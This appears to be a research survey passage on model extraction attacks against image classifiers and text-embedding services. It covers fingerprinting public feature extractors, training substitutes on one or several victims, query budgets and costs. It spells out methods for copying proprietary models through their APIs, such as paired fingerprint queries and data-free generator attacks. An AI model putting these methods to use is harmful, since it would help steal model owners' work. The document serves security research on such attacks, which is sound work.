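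Their breakdown of fidelity is more useful for judging what came from the victim. When substitute and victim had the same architecture, the substitute repeated 95 to 98% of the victim's correct answers but only 21 to 51% of its mistakes. The mistakes are more particular to the victim, since anyone who can label the pictures can supply the correct answers. Shared mistakes still don't prove copying, because networks with the same pretraining may misclassify the same pictures. A pretrained ResNet-34 substitute repeated 51% of a pretrained victim's mistakes and 21% of those made by a victim trained from scratch. Comparing the victim with a network that had never queried it would show how much of this agreement to expect without copying.

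Raj and Varma (2025) report figures on shared pretraining in *Examining the Threat Landscape*. They used ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer pretrained on 14 million pictures, as the substitute and trained it on the victim's hard labels for 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The substitute agreed with a ViT-L/16 victim on 94.28% of CIFAR-10 test pictures, but with a ResNet-18 victim on only 73.20%. They conclude that classifiers built on large pretrained models are easier to steal.

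In this comparison, however, both the owner and the attacker froze the pretrained layers and trained only a new head. The ViT-L/16 victim and its substitute therefore had the same public feature extractor, and the 94.28% measures how well the attacker copied the head. The attack gains nothing on any new task, because the attacker could train the same probe on the public extractor without it. The attack on the ResNet-18 victim also gains nothing on new tasks. In that attack, the substitute scored 83.0% on CIFAR-10 and the victim 80.7%, so some of their disagreement came from the substitute being right where the victim was wrong.

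The difference between victims shrinks when the owner trains every layer. On CIFAR-10, the same substitute agreed with a fully trained ResNet-18 victim on 90.89% of pictures and with a fully trained ViT-B/16, a smaller transformer, on 91.06%. On Caltech-256, a collection of everyday objects, it agreed more with a fully trained ResNet-101 (61.7%) than with the ViT-B/16 victim (57.0%). Much of the weakness that Raj and Varma attribute to large pretrained models may therefore come from owners leaving the public features unchanged.

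The attacker's choice of starting model also mattered. When the victim was a ViT-B/16 with a new head for classifying 67 kinds of indoor scene, a ResNet-34 substitute reached 25.4% agreement with it, and a ViT-L/16 substitute reached 46.8%. Neither result was compared with a control that didn't use the victim.

### Identifying a public extractor

If the owner has put a new head on a public extractor and left the extractor unchanged, the attacker only has to identify the extractor. In grey-box extraction, the attacker already knows which extractor the victim uses, but an attacker without that knowledge can often infer it from the victim's outputs.

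Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, did this with hard labels alone:

1. The attacker collects public networks that the owner might have used, and some ordinary photographs.
2. For each network F and photograph x, the attacker starts from a plain image and adjusts its pixels to minimise ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖. The result, x′, usually looks nothing like x, but F gives both nearly the same features.
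3. The attacker sends x and x′ to the victim. If the victim uses F, its head receives nearly the same vector twice and should return the same label. If it uses another extractor, the labels will often differ.
4. The attacker picks the network with the largest share of matching pairs, or none if no share reaches a threshold, which was 30% for most of the classifiers tested.

The researchers built 126 classifiers from seven public networks, six datasets and three head designs. With 100 pairs for each candidate network, the attack identified the correct network every time. It was less reliable when no candidate was correct, wrongly naming a network for 5 of 36 classifiers trained from scratch and 5 of 18 built on a network outside the candidate list.

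The attack's accuracy generally fell as the owner retrained more of the extractor. In a separate test on 21 CIFAR-10 classifiers, Chen and colleagues retrained every layer while pushing the features away from the public ones. The attack then identified the public extractor behind 7 of the classifiers, down from all 21. An owner who changes a public extractor this way makes its origin harder to identify, but also creates features that are not public and that a thief might want.

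The attack by Chen and colleagues needs the candidate networks' weights to compute how each pixel should change. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, removed that requirement, so the candidates can include embedding services. They estimate the direction of change by nudging the picture forwards and backwards in 100 random directions and measuring how the returned vector changes. Making 50 pictures per candidate takes a million queries to that candidate, which they price at about $100. The victim receives only the 50 finished pictures for each candidate and the ten photographs those pictures imitate.

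The attack identified the extractor behind 16 of 18 image classifiers, built from six extractors and three datasets, and gave no answer for the other two. When the researchers removed the true extractor from the list for the six CIFAR-10 classifiers, the attack wrongly named another one once. Some of the correct answers rested on little evidence. The test measures how many standard deviations each candidate's share of matching labels is from the average over all candidates. With six candidates, the highest possible score is 2.04, and a candidate gets it whenever it is the only one with any matches. For a food classifier built on CLIP, one match among 50 pictures was enough to identify the extractor.

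Fu and colleagues then measured how much this identification helped the attack. They used 50,000 ImageNet photographs to attack three classifiers built on the same public ResNet-50. One substitute model used that same ResNet-50, another used CLIP, and the third was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The victims returned either logits or hard labels.

| Victim's task | Substitute's extractor | Accuracy (logits) | Fidelity (logits) | Fidelity (hard labels) |
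|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Correct | 91.5% | 98.2% | 92.8% |
| | CLIP | 77.4% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| | From scratch | 19.4% | 19.4% | 15.8% |
| House numbers | Correct | 55.8% | 62.0% | 28.5% |
| | CLIP | 8.6% | 8.2% | 7.0% |
| | From scratch | 14.5% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| 101 kinds of food | Correct | 62.6% | 76.4% | 54.7% |
| | CLIP | 29.6% | 24.1% | 20.5% |
| | From scratch | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.7% |

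On CIFAR-10, using the correct extractor raised fidelity from 19% to 98%. As in grey-box extraction, none of that increase reflects stolen features. Ranking the substitutes by fidelity may even put them in the wrong order for someone who wants features. CLIP was trained on far more varied data than the ResNet-50 and would probably work better on many new tasks, but its fidelity was lower because the owner had not used it.

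Having the right extractor doesn't guarantee a good copy of the head either. On house numbers, 50,000 hard labels gave a fidelity of only 28.5%. ImageNet photographs contain few isolated digits, so the attacker learns little from them about how the head distinguishes a 3 from an 8. These heads also had several layers, so the attacker could not solve for them with the linear equations used in grey-box extraction.

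Chen and colleagues had run a similar comparison on four CIFAR-10 classifiers, using CIFAR-100 images as queries. With about 10,000 queries or more, substitutes built on the matching public network had the highest accuracy and fidelity, well above those of substitutes trained from scratch.

### An extractor made public on purpose

Some designs make the extractor public. *Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this to speed up private inference, in which a server classifies encrypted inputs without decrypting them. Computing on encrypted numbers is slow, and earlier systems took more than two minutes per picture to run a whole ResNet-50 this way. Gecko takes about a second, because customers run a public extractor on their own machines and encrypt only the features, and the server applies only a small secret head.

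A public extractor could make the secret head easier to copy, because an attacker only has to learn how known feature vectors, rather than images, map to classes. To limit this risk, Gecko takes features from 52 points in the network instead of using only the final ones. It compresses each set to 2,000 numbers with a fixed random projection and passes all 104,000 to the head.

Wei and colleagues measured the added risk by attacking a Gecko classifier and an ordinary one, both built on the same ResNet-50 and covering 101 kinds of object. The attacker sent ImageNet photographs and received the probability of every class. After 6,400 queries, the substitute for the ordinary classifier reached 93.11% accuracy, compared with 94.54% for the classifier itself. The substitute for Gecko reached 85.71%, compared with 95.48% for Gecko. Reusing the public parts lowered the substitute's accuracy to 83.38%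 when the attacker froze the public network, and to 55.81% when the attacker also kept the exact projections.

These figures probably understate the risk. Each substitute had the same head design as its victim, so the attacker had to fit a head with 104,000 inputs from 6,400 answers. An attacker could instead train an ordinary network on Gecko's answers, and it might do about as well as the one that copied the ordinary classifier, since the two victims label pictures about equally well. The head is also linear, so the equations of grey-box extraction apply. If the returned values are precise enough, about 104,000 suitably varied queries would determine the head completely. An attacker who could see only the 2,048 final features of a ResNet-50 would need about 2,049 queries.

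Another of their experiments supports using more than the final layer. On CIFAR-10, with 200 to 5,000 queries, substitutes were 19 to 27 points more accurate when the victim's head used only final-layer features, even though the number of features was about the same.

An attacker who wants features for a new task can steal nothing from Gecko except the weights that show which features its owner found useful.

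### What counts as stealing

An attacker who gets the features from a pretrained network and only the labels from the victim may not have stolen a model at all. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, argue that attacks aimed at accuracy should count as successful only if copying a model costs less than collecting data, labelling it and training a model on it. They argue that an attacker who already has suitable data mostly saves on labels, which can be bought elsewhere.

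Their main experiment comes close to comparing attackers with and without the victim. They gave attackers a share of the victim's own training data, labelled with the victim's full probabilities, its hard labels, or the true labels. The resulting substitutes reached nearly the same accuracy, both on CIFAR-10 and on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also learned at about the same speed. The amount of data mattered far more than the source of the labels. On CIFAR-10, where the victim scored 95.5%, an attacker with 10% of the victim's training images reached 79.2% and one with 50% reached 92.1%.

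Unrelated pictures helped mainly attackers who had little of the training data. Adding them to the query set gained up to 50 points for an attacker with 1% of the training data, but at most 1.4 points for one with half of it. Shafran and colleagues then altered the victim to return consistent but false outputs whenever its confidence was low. This removed most of the benefit of unrelated pictures, which suggests that the benefit had depended on the victim returning informative outputs for them.

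The cost estimate starts from a price of $2,400 for having Amazon's workers label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. An attack that needs 20 million generated queries saves money only if each costs less than $0.00012. An attacker with 3,000 relevant pictures could pay up to 80 cents per query. The 80-cent limit is too high because it holds only if the copy is as good as the original, and even with 5,000 pictures the copy's accuracy was 16 points below the victim's.

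Shafran and colleagues accept that some attackers benefit from querying a victim, since labels for medical scans, for example, may cost more than queries. The victim's probabilities also give an attacker more information than hard labels when the attacker has little relevant data. With 1% of the training pictures plus random noise images, an attacker reached 47.2% using full probabilities and 26.4% using hard labels.

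The best reply is that real attackers often lack the data that would let them do without the victim, and they can do well without that data. Fu and colleagues used only ImageNet photographs and still reached 91.5% on CIFAR-10 with 50,000 queries. Oliynyk and colleagues used 45,000 generated pictures in place of 20 million queries and reached up to 79%, which would raise the break-even price to about 5 cents a query. The second example is weaker because the researchers could score the victim's accuracy on the generated pictures, so each picture must have had an intended class. An attacker could have used those classes as labels and trained a model without the victim.

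The cost test also doesn't measure the harm to the owner, who loses customers to a competing service whether or not the thief could have bought the same labels elsewhere.

This reply is convincing for the theft of a service but much less so for the theft of features. Fu and colleagues' attack succeeded with unrelated photographs because the attacker had already downloaded the victim's extractor, so the attacker gained no features. In Tian and colleagues' distillation tests, adding a teacher's probabilities to the true labels helped a student little on new tasks, which fits Shafran and colleagues' view of the victim as a source of labels. Feature theft would matter most if the owner had trained a private extractor better than any public one. The closest cases here are the victims trained from scratch in Atli and colleagues' study, but these were small networks with ordinary data, and the attack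 copied them worst.

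## More victims and more classes

An attacker can query several classifiers and train one substitute on all their outputs. The substitute might recover features that no single victim reveals, because a head with K classes exposes at most K − 1 directions of feature space.

No published study seems to have extracted one feature extractor from several closed classifiers, varied the number of classifiers or their classes, and compared the distances and clusters in the copy's features with those in the victims'. The nearest experiments measured only accuracy. *Army of Thieves* (2024) uses several substitute models to choose the queries, but it attacks only one victim.

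### From one victim to a hundred

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Learn from APIs*, came closest. Their victims were up to 100 small networks that returned full probabilities. Each sorted photographs into five classes, drawn at random from 64 classes of CIFAR-FS, a version of CIFAR-100. The attacker had no pictures and no pretrained model, and repeated these steps:

1. Pick a victim and generate pictures for it, starting from random noise and adjusting them through many queries until the victim assigns each picture to a chosen class.
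2. Briefly train a copy of the substitute to match the victim's probabilities on 30 of these pictures.
3. Test the copy on 30 other pictures, and adjust the substitute's starting weights so that the same brief training would have brought the copy closer to the victim.
4. From time to time, combine stored pictures from different victims into new five-class tasks, and adjust the starting weights on those too.

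This produces starting weights from which a network can learn a new task quickly. Hu and colleagues tested them on 600 tasks, each with five classes that no victim had learned, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. The second column below shows the average number of different classes that such random draws would cover.

| Victims | Classes covered | Accuracy, 1 labelled picture per class | Accuracy, 5 per class |
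|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 30.8% | 33.9% |
| 10 | 36 | 32.4% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 51 | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| 50 | 63 | 34.8% | 46.6% |
| 100 | 64 | 35.5% | 47.6% |

Most of the improvement came while new victims were still adding classes. Going from 50 to 100 victims added about one class and one point of accuracy, and each accuracy figure has a margin of about 0.8 points. Hu and colleagues credit the last gains to extra information about how the classes relate to one another. Because victims and classes increased together, the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers also tried victims with ten classes each, but they tested the result on ten-class tasks, which are harder, so the effect of using victims with more classes remains unknown.

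The victims were mainly useful for producing labelled pictures, and copying their probabilities added little to the final accuracy. Step 4 uses the generated pictures and their intended classes as ordinary labelled data. With 100 victims, this step alone reached 44.5% accuracy from five labelled pictures per class. Matching the victims' probabilities raised this to 46.9%, and generating pictures near the victims' decision boundaries raised it to 47.6%.

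The test also differs from a linear probe, because the network adjusts its weights to each new task instead of keeping its features frozen. The no-victim baseline was weak because it started from random weights. It scored 20.6%, and a public pretrained network might have scored higher than every row of the table.

Mixing victims of three different architectures made almost no difference, with 46.9% accuracy on CIFAR-FS against 47.6% for victims of the same architecture. Mixing subjects appeared to lower accuracy more. When the victims' classes and the test tasks both came from three datasets, accuracy was 40.2%, compared with an average of 43.5% for separate attacks on the three datasets. But the mixed victims had to cover 228 classes instead of 64 or 100, so thinner coverage, rather than a conflict between subjects, could explain the drop.

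*Learning Task-Agnostic Embedding of Multiple Black-Box Experts for Multi-Task Model Fusion* (Hoang, Lam and colleagues, 2020) combined two or three classifiers that returned probabilities. The method is meant to separate the patterns that determine a prediction from those that don't, such as the slant of a handwritten digit, and recombine them for a new task. With three victims trained on Mini-ImageNet, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the fused model was 43.8% accurate on five unseen classes, given five labelled pictures of each. A model trained from scratch on the same pictures reached 27.2%. On pairs of unseen handwritten digits, training from scratch did slightly better, at 89.2% against 88.8%.

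Unlike the model trained from scratch, the fused model also learned from unlabelled pictures, so the 17-point gain on Mini-ImageNet can't be attributed to the victims alone. Hoang and colleagues did not vary the number of victims within a dataset.

### Victims that share a feature extractor

The algebra is simplest when one company trains a private feature extractor and sells several classifiers that use it, each with its own head. Suppose victim i has Kᵢ classes. Its answers give Kᵢ − 1 logit gaps, each a weighted sum of the same d features plus a constant. Stacking the gaps from all the victims gives

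y(x) = D f(x) + c,

where D has one row of weight differences for each gap and c holds the bias differences. D has d columns and Σ(Kᵢ − 1) rows, and its rank can't exceed either number. Together, the victims therefore expose at most

min(d, Σ(Kᵢ − 1))

directions. For an extractor with 64 features:

| Victims | Gaps | Most directions exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with 10 classes each | 63 | 63 |
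| Eight with 10 classes each | 72 | 64 |
| One with 70 classes | 69 | 64 |
| One with 100 classes | 99 | 64 |

Seven ten-class victims have 70 classes in total, but their outputs still miss at least one feature direction that a single 70-class victim could expose. A softmax reveals only the differences between the scores of its own classes, so each ten-class victim gives at most nine independent differences. The seven victims together give at most 63, while the single victim could give 69.

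Separate victims can make the remaining gaps much easier to read, though. In the sparrow example, a single four-class victim gave car and truck probabilities that both rounded to zero. If the company instead sold a bird classifier and a vehicle classifier with the same weights, the vehicle classifier would have to divide all its probability between car and truck, giving 0.73 and 0.27. The gap between the two logits is 1 in both cases, but with the vehicle classifier it is still visible after rounding and has a real effect on the substitute's training loss.

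Once D has rank d, the identifiability proof for a single victim also applies to several, because each equation in the proof compares two classes of the same victim. Suppose a substitute has d features, and its heads match every victim exactly and span all d directions. Then its features equal the victims' features up to an invertible linear map.

Distances remain undetermined however many victims the attacker queries, because that map can stretch the feature space unevenly. But a large and varied set of victims can support a good guess. For two inputs with feature vectors u and v, the squared distance between their stacked outputs is

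‖D(u − v)‖² = Σⱼ (rⱼ·(u − v))²,

where the rⱼ are the rows of D. If the rows point evenly in all directions, this sum is proportional to ‖u − v‖², and inputs that are neighbours in the outputs are also neighbours in the victims' feature space. The attacker could use output distances as an estimate but couldn't check from the outputs how even the rows are.

Some companies might let customers train their own heads on a private extractor. An attacker could then create new victims by uploading pictures under arbitrary labels until the heads cover every direction in the extractor's feature space.

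The bound also gives a prediction that researchers could test in a small experiment. They could freeze a 64-feature extractor, attach up to 12 ten-class heads, and measure how well a linear map recovers the features from the stacked logits. Recovery of the full feature space should improve with each new head up to the eighth and then level off, unless the heads overlap.

### Overlapping tasks

Two ten-class victims with six classes in common expose 18 gaps if each victim's nine are counted separately. If both heads use the same weights for the shared classes, five of the gaps are duplicates, so the victims expose at most 13 directions. Two victims with the same ten classes and weights expose nine directions, the same number as one victim.

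Heads that a company trains separately will rarely have identical weights, even for the same class, so the rank of D may still reach the full count. The extra directions can be too faint to use. Take an extractor with two features and two victims with two classes each, whose weight differences are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). Their outputs, without biases, are

y₁ = f₁ and y₂ = f₁ + 0.1 f₂.

These two directions are independent, so the attacker can solve for both features using f₁ = y₁ and f₂ = 10(y₂ − y₁). But if rounding shifts each output by up to 0.05, the first feature is off by at most 0.05 and the second by up to 1. The attacker could have recovered both features equally accurately if the second victim's weight differences had been (0, 1).

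Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020) gave this idea a general form in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*. In their setting, a learner trains one shared feature extractor and a separate head for each of t tasks, using n examples per task. The learner then keeps the extractor and fits a new head to m examples of a new task. Their diversity condition requires that any extractor that does nearly as well as the true one on the training tasks also does nearly as well on the new task. A number ν measures how strongly this holds. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a small slack term, the extra error on the new task is at most about

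(1/ν) · [√(C_f / nt) + √(C_h / n)] + √(C_h / m),

where C_f and C_h measure how flexible the families of extractors and heads are.

The first term is the error from learning the extractor, and it shrinks with the total number of examples from all tasks. The middle term is the error from fitting the training heads and depends only on the number of examples per task, so extra victims don't reduce it, and they increase it if all the victims share a fixed number of queries. The last term is the error from learning the new head. A small ν magnifies the first two terms. For linear heads, ν depends on the smallest eigenvalue of DᵀD/t, which measures how much the heads use the direction they use least. In the two-feature example, replacing the second victim with the one at right angles to the first raises this eigenvalue about 200-fold.

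The theorem assumes that the tasks share an extractor, which is true when the victims all use one private extractor. It also assumes that the inputs for all the tasks, including the new one, come from the same source. An attacker who queries the victims with unrelated photographs violates this assumption. The formula gives an upper limit on the error, so a small ν removes the guarantee but does not prove that the features will transfer badly.

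Older experiments on real photographs suggest that the number of classes matters less than these formulas might imply. In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) pretrained AlexNet, an early image network, on altered versions of ImageNet and tested its features on detecting objects, recognising actions and classifying scenes. Merging the 1,000 classes into 127 broader ones reduced performance only slightly. When the total number of pictures was fixed, having more classes was not clearly better than having more pictures of each class.

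A head with 127 classes exposes at most 126 directions in the space of 4,096 features that AlexNet computes just before it. Since the features still transferred well, the network must have learned much more than the directions its head used. Merging the classes changed the labels but kept the same varied pictures. Someone copying a victim with a few broad classes could likewise query it with a wide range of photographs. But Huh, Agrawal and Efros had more than a million pictures with true labels, and their result may not hold for a few thousand queries.

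### Victims with different feature extractors

Classifiers from different companies will usually have different feature extractors. Their stacked outputs then come from several feature spaces, so an attacker has no single f to recover. Each victim also adds its own features, so the limit on exposed directions can exceed d. The limit is the sum of min(dᵢ, Kᵢ − 1) over the victims, where victim i has dᵢ features and Kᵢ classes.

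An attacker can still train one extractor on all the answers by giving the substitute a shared trunk, g, and a separate head for each victim. Training minimises

L = Σᵢ λᵢ (1/Nᵢ) Σₓ H(pᵢ(x), qᵢ(x)), with qᵢ(x) = softmax(Vᵢ g(x) + cᵢ).

pᵢ(x) is victim i's output for input x, Nᵢ is the number of inputs for which that victim returned an output, and H is the cross-entropy. Vᵢ and cᵢ are the weights and biases of the substitute's head for that victim, and λᵢ scales the victim's contribution to the loss. The attacker trains each head on one victim's outputs and the trunk g on the outputs of all the victims, then discards the heads and keeps g.

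Separate heads avoid a problem that *Unifying Heterogeneous Classifiers with Distillation* (2019) describes. A classifier can divide its probability only among its own classes. A vehicle classifier given a picture of a cat still returns vehicle probabilities that add up to 1, so an attacker can't simply merge them with an animal classifier's output. *Knowledge Amalgamation from Heterogeneous Networks by Common Feature Learning* (2019) stacks the teachers' scores into one long target instead. If two teachers share a class, the student learns two scores for it, and the method treats them as one class only at test time. The method also trains the student on the teachers' internal features, which a closed classifier would not return.

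A toy case shows what a second victim could add. Suppose one victim has a single feature that is 1 for trucks and −1 for birds, and another has a single feature that is 1 for red things and −1 for white ones. A shared trunk could learn both:

| Photograph | First victim's feature | Second victim's feature | Trunk's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red truck | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| White truck | 1 | −1 | (1, −1) |
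| Red bird | −1 | 1 | (−1, 1) |
| White bird | −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) |

With equal numbers of each kind of photograph, a linear probe on either victim's feature can identify red trucks with at most 75% accuracy, which it gets by always answering no. On the trunk's features, the rule "first plus second is more than 1" classifies every photograph correctly. The copy can therefore be used for a task that a linear probe can't solve from either victim's feature alone.

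The trunk's distances match neither victim's. The first victim puts the red truck at the same point as the white truck, and the second puts it with the red bird. In the trunk, the red truck is equally far from the white truck and the red bird. The heads could compensate for any rescaling of the two features, so training doesn't determine which neighbour should be closer. An evaluator would have to choose a victim for comparison before judging whether such a copy preserves distance structure.

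### When victims interfere

Whether training on one victim helps with another depends on how their corrections to the trunk's weights combine. If L₁ and L₂ are the losses for two victims, a small step of size η that reduces the first changes the second by about

−η ∇L₁ · ∇L₂.

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and the step helps with both victims. This is likely when both victims use the same intermediate features, such as feathers or wheels. If the gradients point in opposing directions, progress on one victim undoes progress on the other.

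A small trunk makes conflict more likely. Its heads are linear, so 64 features can reproduce at most 64 independent gaps, while ten unrelated victims with ten classes each can produce 90. A trunk with 512 features has room for 56 such victims. *DUNE* (2025), which is about distilling very different vision networks into one, notes that teachers can differ in the tasks they were designed for and the data they were trained on. Either difference could lead two victims to group the same photographs in conflicting ways.

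The choice of λᵢ also matters. *Meta-Learning with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2024) trained models on batches of 16 tasks and found that easy tasks dominated training. Training on only the eight tasks with the highest losses in each batch led to lower losses. In another test, replacing one of the 16 tasks with a task from an unrelated category reduced accuracy on test tasks. An attacker who weights all victims equally might run into the same problems, although the paper's models learned from datasets rather than from other models' predictions.

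Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) directly measured interference among black-box classifiers in *Continual Learning From a Stream of APIs*. They trained one network to copy several victims in turn, using generated images and the victims' outputs. They split the classes of CIFAR-10 among five victims and those of CIFAR-100 among ten. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on a victim's task between when the copy learned it and the end of training.

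| Victims | Real pictures available | Average accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, CIFAR-10 | None | 70.6% | 10.0 points |
| Five, CIFAR-10 | 10% of the training data | 86.2% | −7.1 points |
| Ten, CIFAR-100 | None | 30.5% | 21.4 points |
| Ten, CIFAR-100 | 10% of the training data | 51.9% | −7.1 points |

A network trained on all the labelled data at once reached 93.7% on the CIFAR-10 tasks and 78.5% on the CIFAR-100 tasks. Without real pictures, the copy lost much of what it had learned from earlier victims. The negative numbers mean that, with some real pictures, its accuracy on earlier tasks rose as it learned later ones. Learning from later victims might have caused this improvement, but the copy also kept training on stored pictures from the earlier tasks, and that extra training could explain it.

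One way Yang and colleagues reduce forgetting is to penalise changes in the distances between inputs. They freeze a version of the copy before it learns from a new victim, then compare the distances between pairs of inputs at each layer of the frozen and current versions. In a test with five text classifiers, the full method lost 5.7 points to forgetting, compared with 12.5 without the distance penalty and 17.2 without both the penalty and stored examples. Keeping the distances stable evidently reduced forgetting. However, the penalty preserves only the copy's own distances, which may never have matched any victim's.

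Using victims with different architectures had no consistent effect on the copy's accuracy. With no real pictures, the copy of five CIFAR-10 victims scored 72.5% when their architectures differed and 70.6% when they were the same. For the ten CIFAR-100 victims, different architectures lowered accuracy from 30.5% to 23.5%.

An attacker who can query every victim throughout would face less forgetting than this, because the shared-trunk loss includes all the victims at every stage. Yang and colleagues tested only the victims' own tasks. A copy that can no longer label a victim's classes might still have features useful for a new task, which a linear probe could check.

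### Two commercial services in one student

In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) combined two real services, although both returned feature vectors instead of predictions. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large turns a text into 3,072 numbers, and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 turns it into 1,024. Customers use such vectors for search. They store a vector for each document and retrieve the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's, so the results depend directly on how texts are arranged in feature space.

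The researchers collected vectors for about 8.7 million passages and search queries, paying OpenAI roughly $88 and Cohere roughly $68. Starting from BERT-large, a version of BERT with 1,024 features, they trained copies to produce vectors that point in the same direction as the service's. For the combined copy, the target was the two services' vectors joined end to end, 4,096 numbers in total. The scores below are averages over six search tests. They range from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

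| Source of the vectors | Original vectors | BERT-large copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 59.1 | 56.7 |
| OpenAI | 60.2 | 55.0 |
| Both, joined | 62.6 | 57.7 |

The copy of both services scored one point higher on average than the better single copy. It did better than the Cohere copy on four tests and worse on two, by 0.5 points on one and by 3.5 on a search of scientific papers about COVID-19. It beat both original services on only one test, which used the same collection of web passages it was trained on. The two original services joined together scored 2.4 points higher than the better one alone, so the copy got less than half the benefit of combining them. This may be because 1,024 features can't linearly reproduce 4,096 numbers unless many of those numbers are redundant.

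Joining the vectors also changes the distances. Both services return vectors of length 1, so the cosine similarity of two joined vectors is the average of the two services' similarities. Suppose one service gives a search query a similarity of 0.9 to document A and 0.7 to document B, and the other gives 0.5 and 0.8. The averages are 0.70 and 0.75, so B ranks first, although the first service ranks A first. The student's target is therefore a compromise between the two services' arrangements, and the service whose similarities vary more has more influence on it. The higher search scores mean that the compromise was useful, but not that the student preserved either service's neighbours.

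The single copies came closer to preserving a victim's arrangement of vectors. Tamber and colleagues used a copy for the search queries while the documents kept their original vectors from the service, which can work only if the two sets are compatible. On 17 search tests outside the training collection, the Cohere copy averaged 51.9, against 52.8 for Cohere alone. The OpenAI copy averaged 47.4, against 52.5 for OpenAI alone. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's service was easier to copy because, like the copy, it started from a version of BERT.

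Someone attacking several closed classifiers could stack their logits in the same way and train a student on the combined list. The distances would again be a compromise, this time among the few directions that each head exposes. Tamber and colleagues gained one point using thousands of numbers per text, so their result gives little basis for predicting what two lists of ten class scores would add.

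## How many queries it takes

A ten-class classifier that returns complete soft labels gives an attacker nine independent numbers per query, because the ten probabilities must add up to 1. A hard label carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so 60,000 hard labels hold no more than 25 kilobytes. Soft labels rounded to two decimals fall in between, with at most 42 bits each, because there are about 4.3 trillion ways to divide 100 percentage points among ten classes.

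Most answers give the attacker less than the maximum information, because the attacker can partly predict them. Suppose a substitute model assigns 95% probability to one class as the victim's label for a photograph and splits the remaining 5% evenly among the other nine classes. If those probabilities are accurate, the victim's hard label adds 0.44 bits on average.

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) measured how much accuracy a substitute loses when it is trained on less than the classifier's full probabilities. They copied a classifier of 256 kinds of object by sending it ImageNet photographs. Substitutes trained on only the predicted class reached 76 to 84% of the accuracy of those trained on full probabilities, depending on the number of queries. Substitutes trained on the top two probabilities reached 91%, those trained on the top five 96%, and those trained on all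 the probabilities rounded to two decimals 99%.

Rounding therefore hardly hinders an attacker who only wants to copy the classifier's labels. It may hinder one who wants to copy its features more, because it removes the small probabilities needed to match logits. In Nielsen and colleagues' experiments, matching logits helped students keep their teacher's finer distinctions.

### Dividing 60,000 queries

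An attacker with access to six ten-class victims can use 60,000 queries in several ways that all return 540,000 free numbers. The last column applies if the victims share one extractor with at least 54 features.

| Allocation | Different inputs | Numbers per input | Most feature directions exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 inputs to one victim | 60,000 | 9 | 9 |
| The same 10,000 inputs to each of six | 10,000 | 54 | 54 |
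| A different 10,000 inputs to each of six | 60,000 | 9 | 54 |

No number of inputs sent to a single victim can expose more than nine directions. Sending every query to one victim does cover more inputs, so it is the obvious choice for copying that victim's labels.

Sending the same inputs to all six victims covers fewer inputs but distinguishes them in more ways. The attacker can also combine the 54 numbers for each input into a vector and use the distances between vectors to roughly estimate the victims' own distances between inputs. The advantage shrinks if the victims have similar classes.

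If the attacker sends a different set of 10,000 inputs to each of six victims, a substitute with a shared trunk and six heads can learn from 60,000 inputs and all six victims. But the attacker never sees two victims' answers to the same input, so the trunk has to connect them, and each head has only 10,000 examples to learn from. In the transfer bound by Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, cutting the examples per task to a sixth makes the error from fitting the training heads about 2.4 times as large. No published experiment seems to have compared these ways of dividing queries among victims.

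### Accuracy at large budgets

The main experiment in *Knockoff Nets* used 60,000 queries. Victims and substitutes were ResNet-34 networks that started from ImageNet weights, and the victims returned a probability for every class. The last two columns give the accuracy of substitutes trained on the victim's outputs for either its own training images or 60,000 random ImageNet images.

| Victim's task | Training pictures | Victim | Copy (own pictures) | Copy (ImageNet) |
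|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 23,300 | 78.8% | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| 200 bird species | 6,000 | 76.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 14,300 | 74.9% | 74.4% | 66.5% |
| 5 stages of diabetic eye disease | 34,100 | 58.1% | 54.3% | 47.7% |

About 6,000 relevant pictures produced a slightly better copy of the bird classifier than 60,000 ordinary photographs, although only two of the 200 species have a matching ImageNet class. Orekondy and colleagues also spent about $30 on queries to copy a commercial service that recognises facial characteristics, and their substitutes performed 76 to 82% as well as the service.

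All these figures measure accuracy on the victim's own task. The substitutes were also pretrained on ImageNet, so they had good general features before the attack, and the experiment doesn't show whether the victim's 60,000 answers improved those features for a new task.

Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, used no real pictures and needed far more queries. Their attack trains two networks against each other. A generator turns random noise into pictures on which the substitute and the victim disagree, and the substitute learns to match the victim's answers. Improving the generator requires knowing how the victim's answer changes as a picture changes. The victim's weights are hidden, so the attacker sends each picture twice, once with a tiny random alteration, and compares the answers. In the default setting, five of every seven queries train the substitute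 and the other two are used for these comparisons.

Two million queries to a house-number classifier with 96.2% accuracy produced a copy with 95.2% accuracy. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy was harder to copy. The copy reached 88.1% after 20 million queries and 89.9% after 30 million. Orekondy and colleagues quote prices of $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries for image services, so 20 million queries would cost $20,000 to $40,000. Shafran and colleagues put the cost of labelling all of CIFAR-10 by hand at $2,400.

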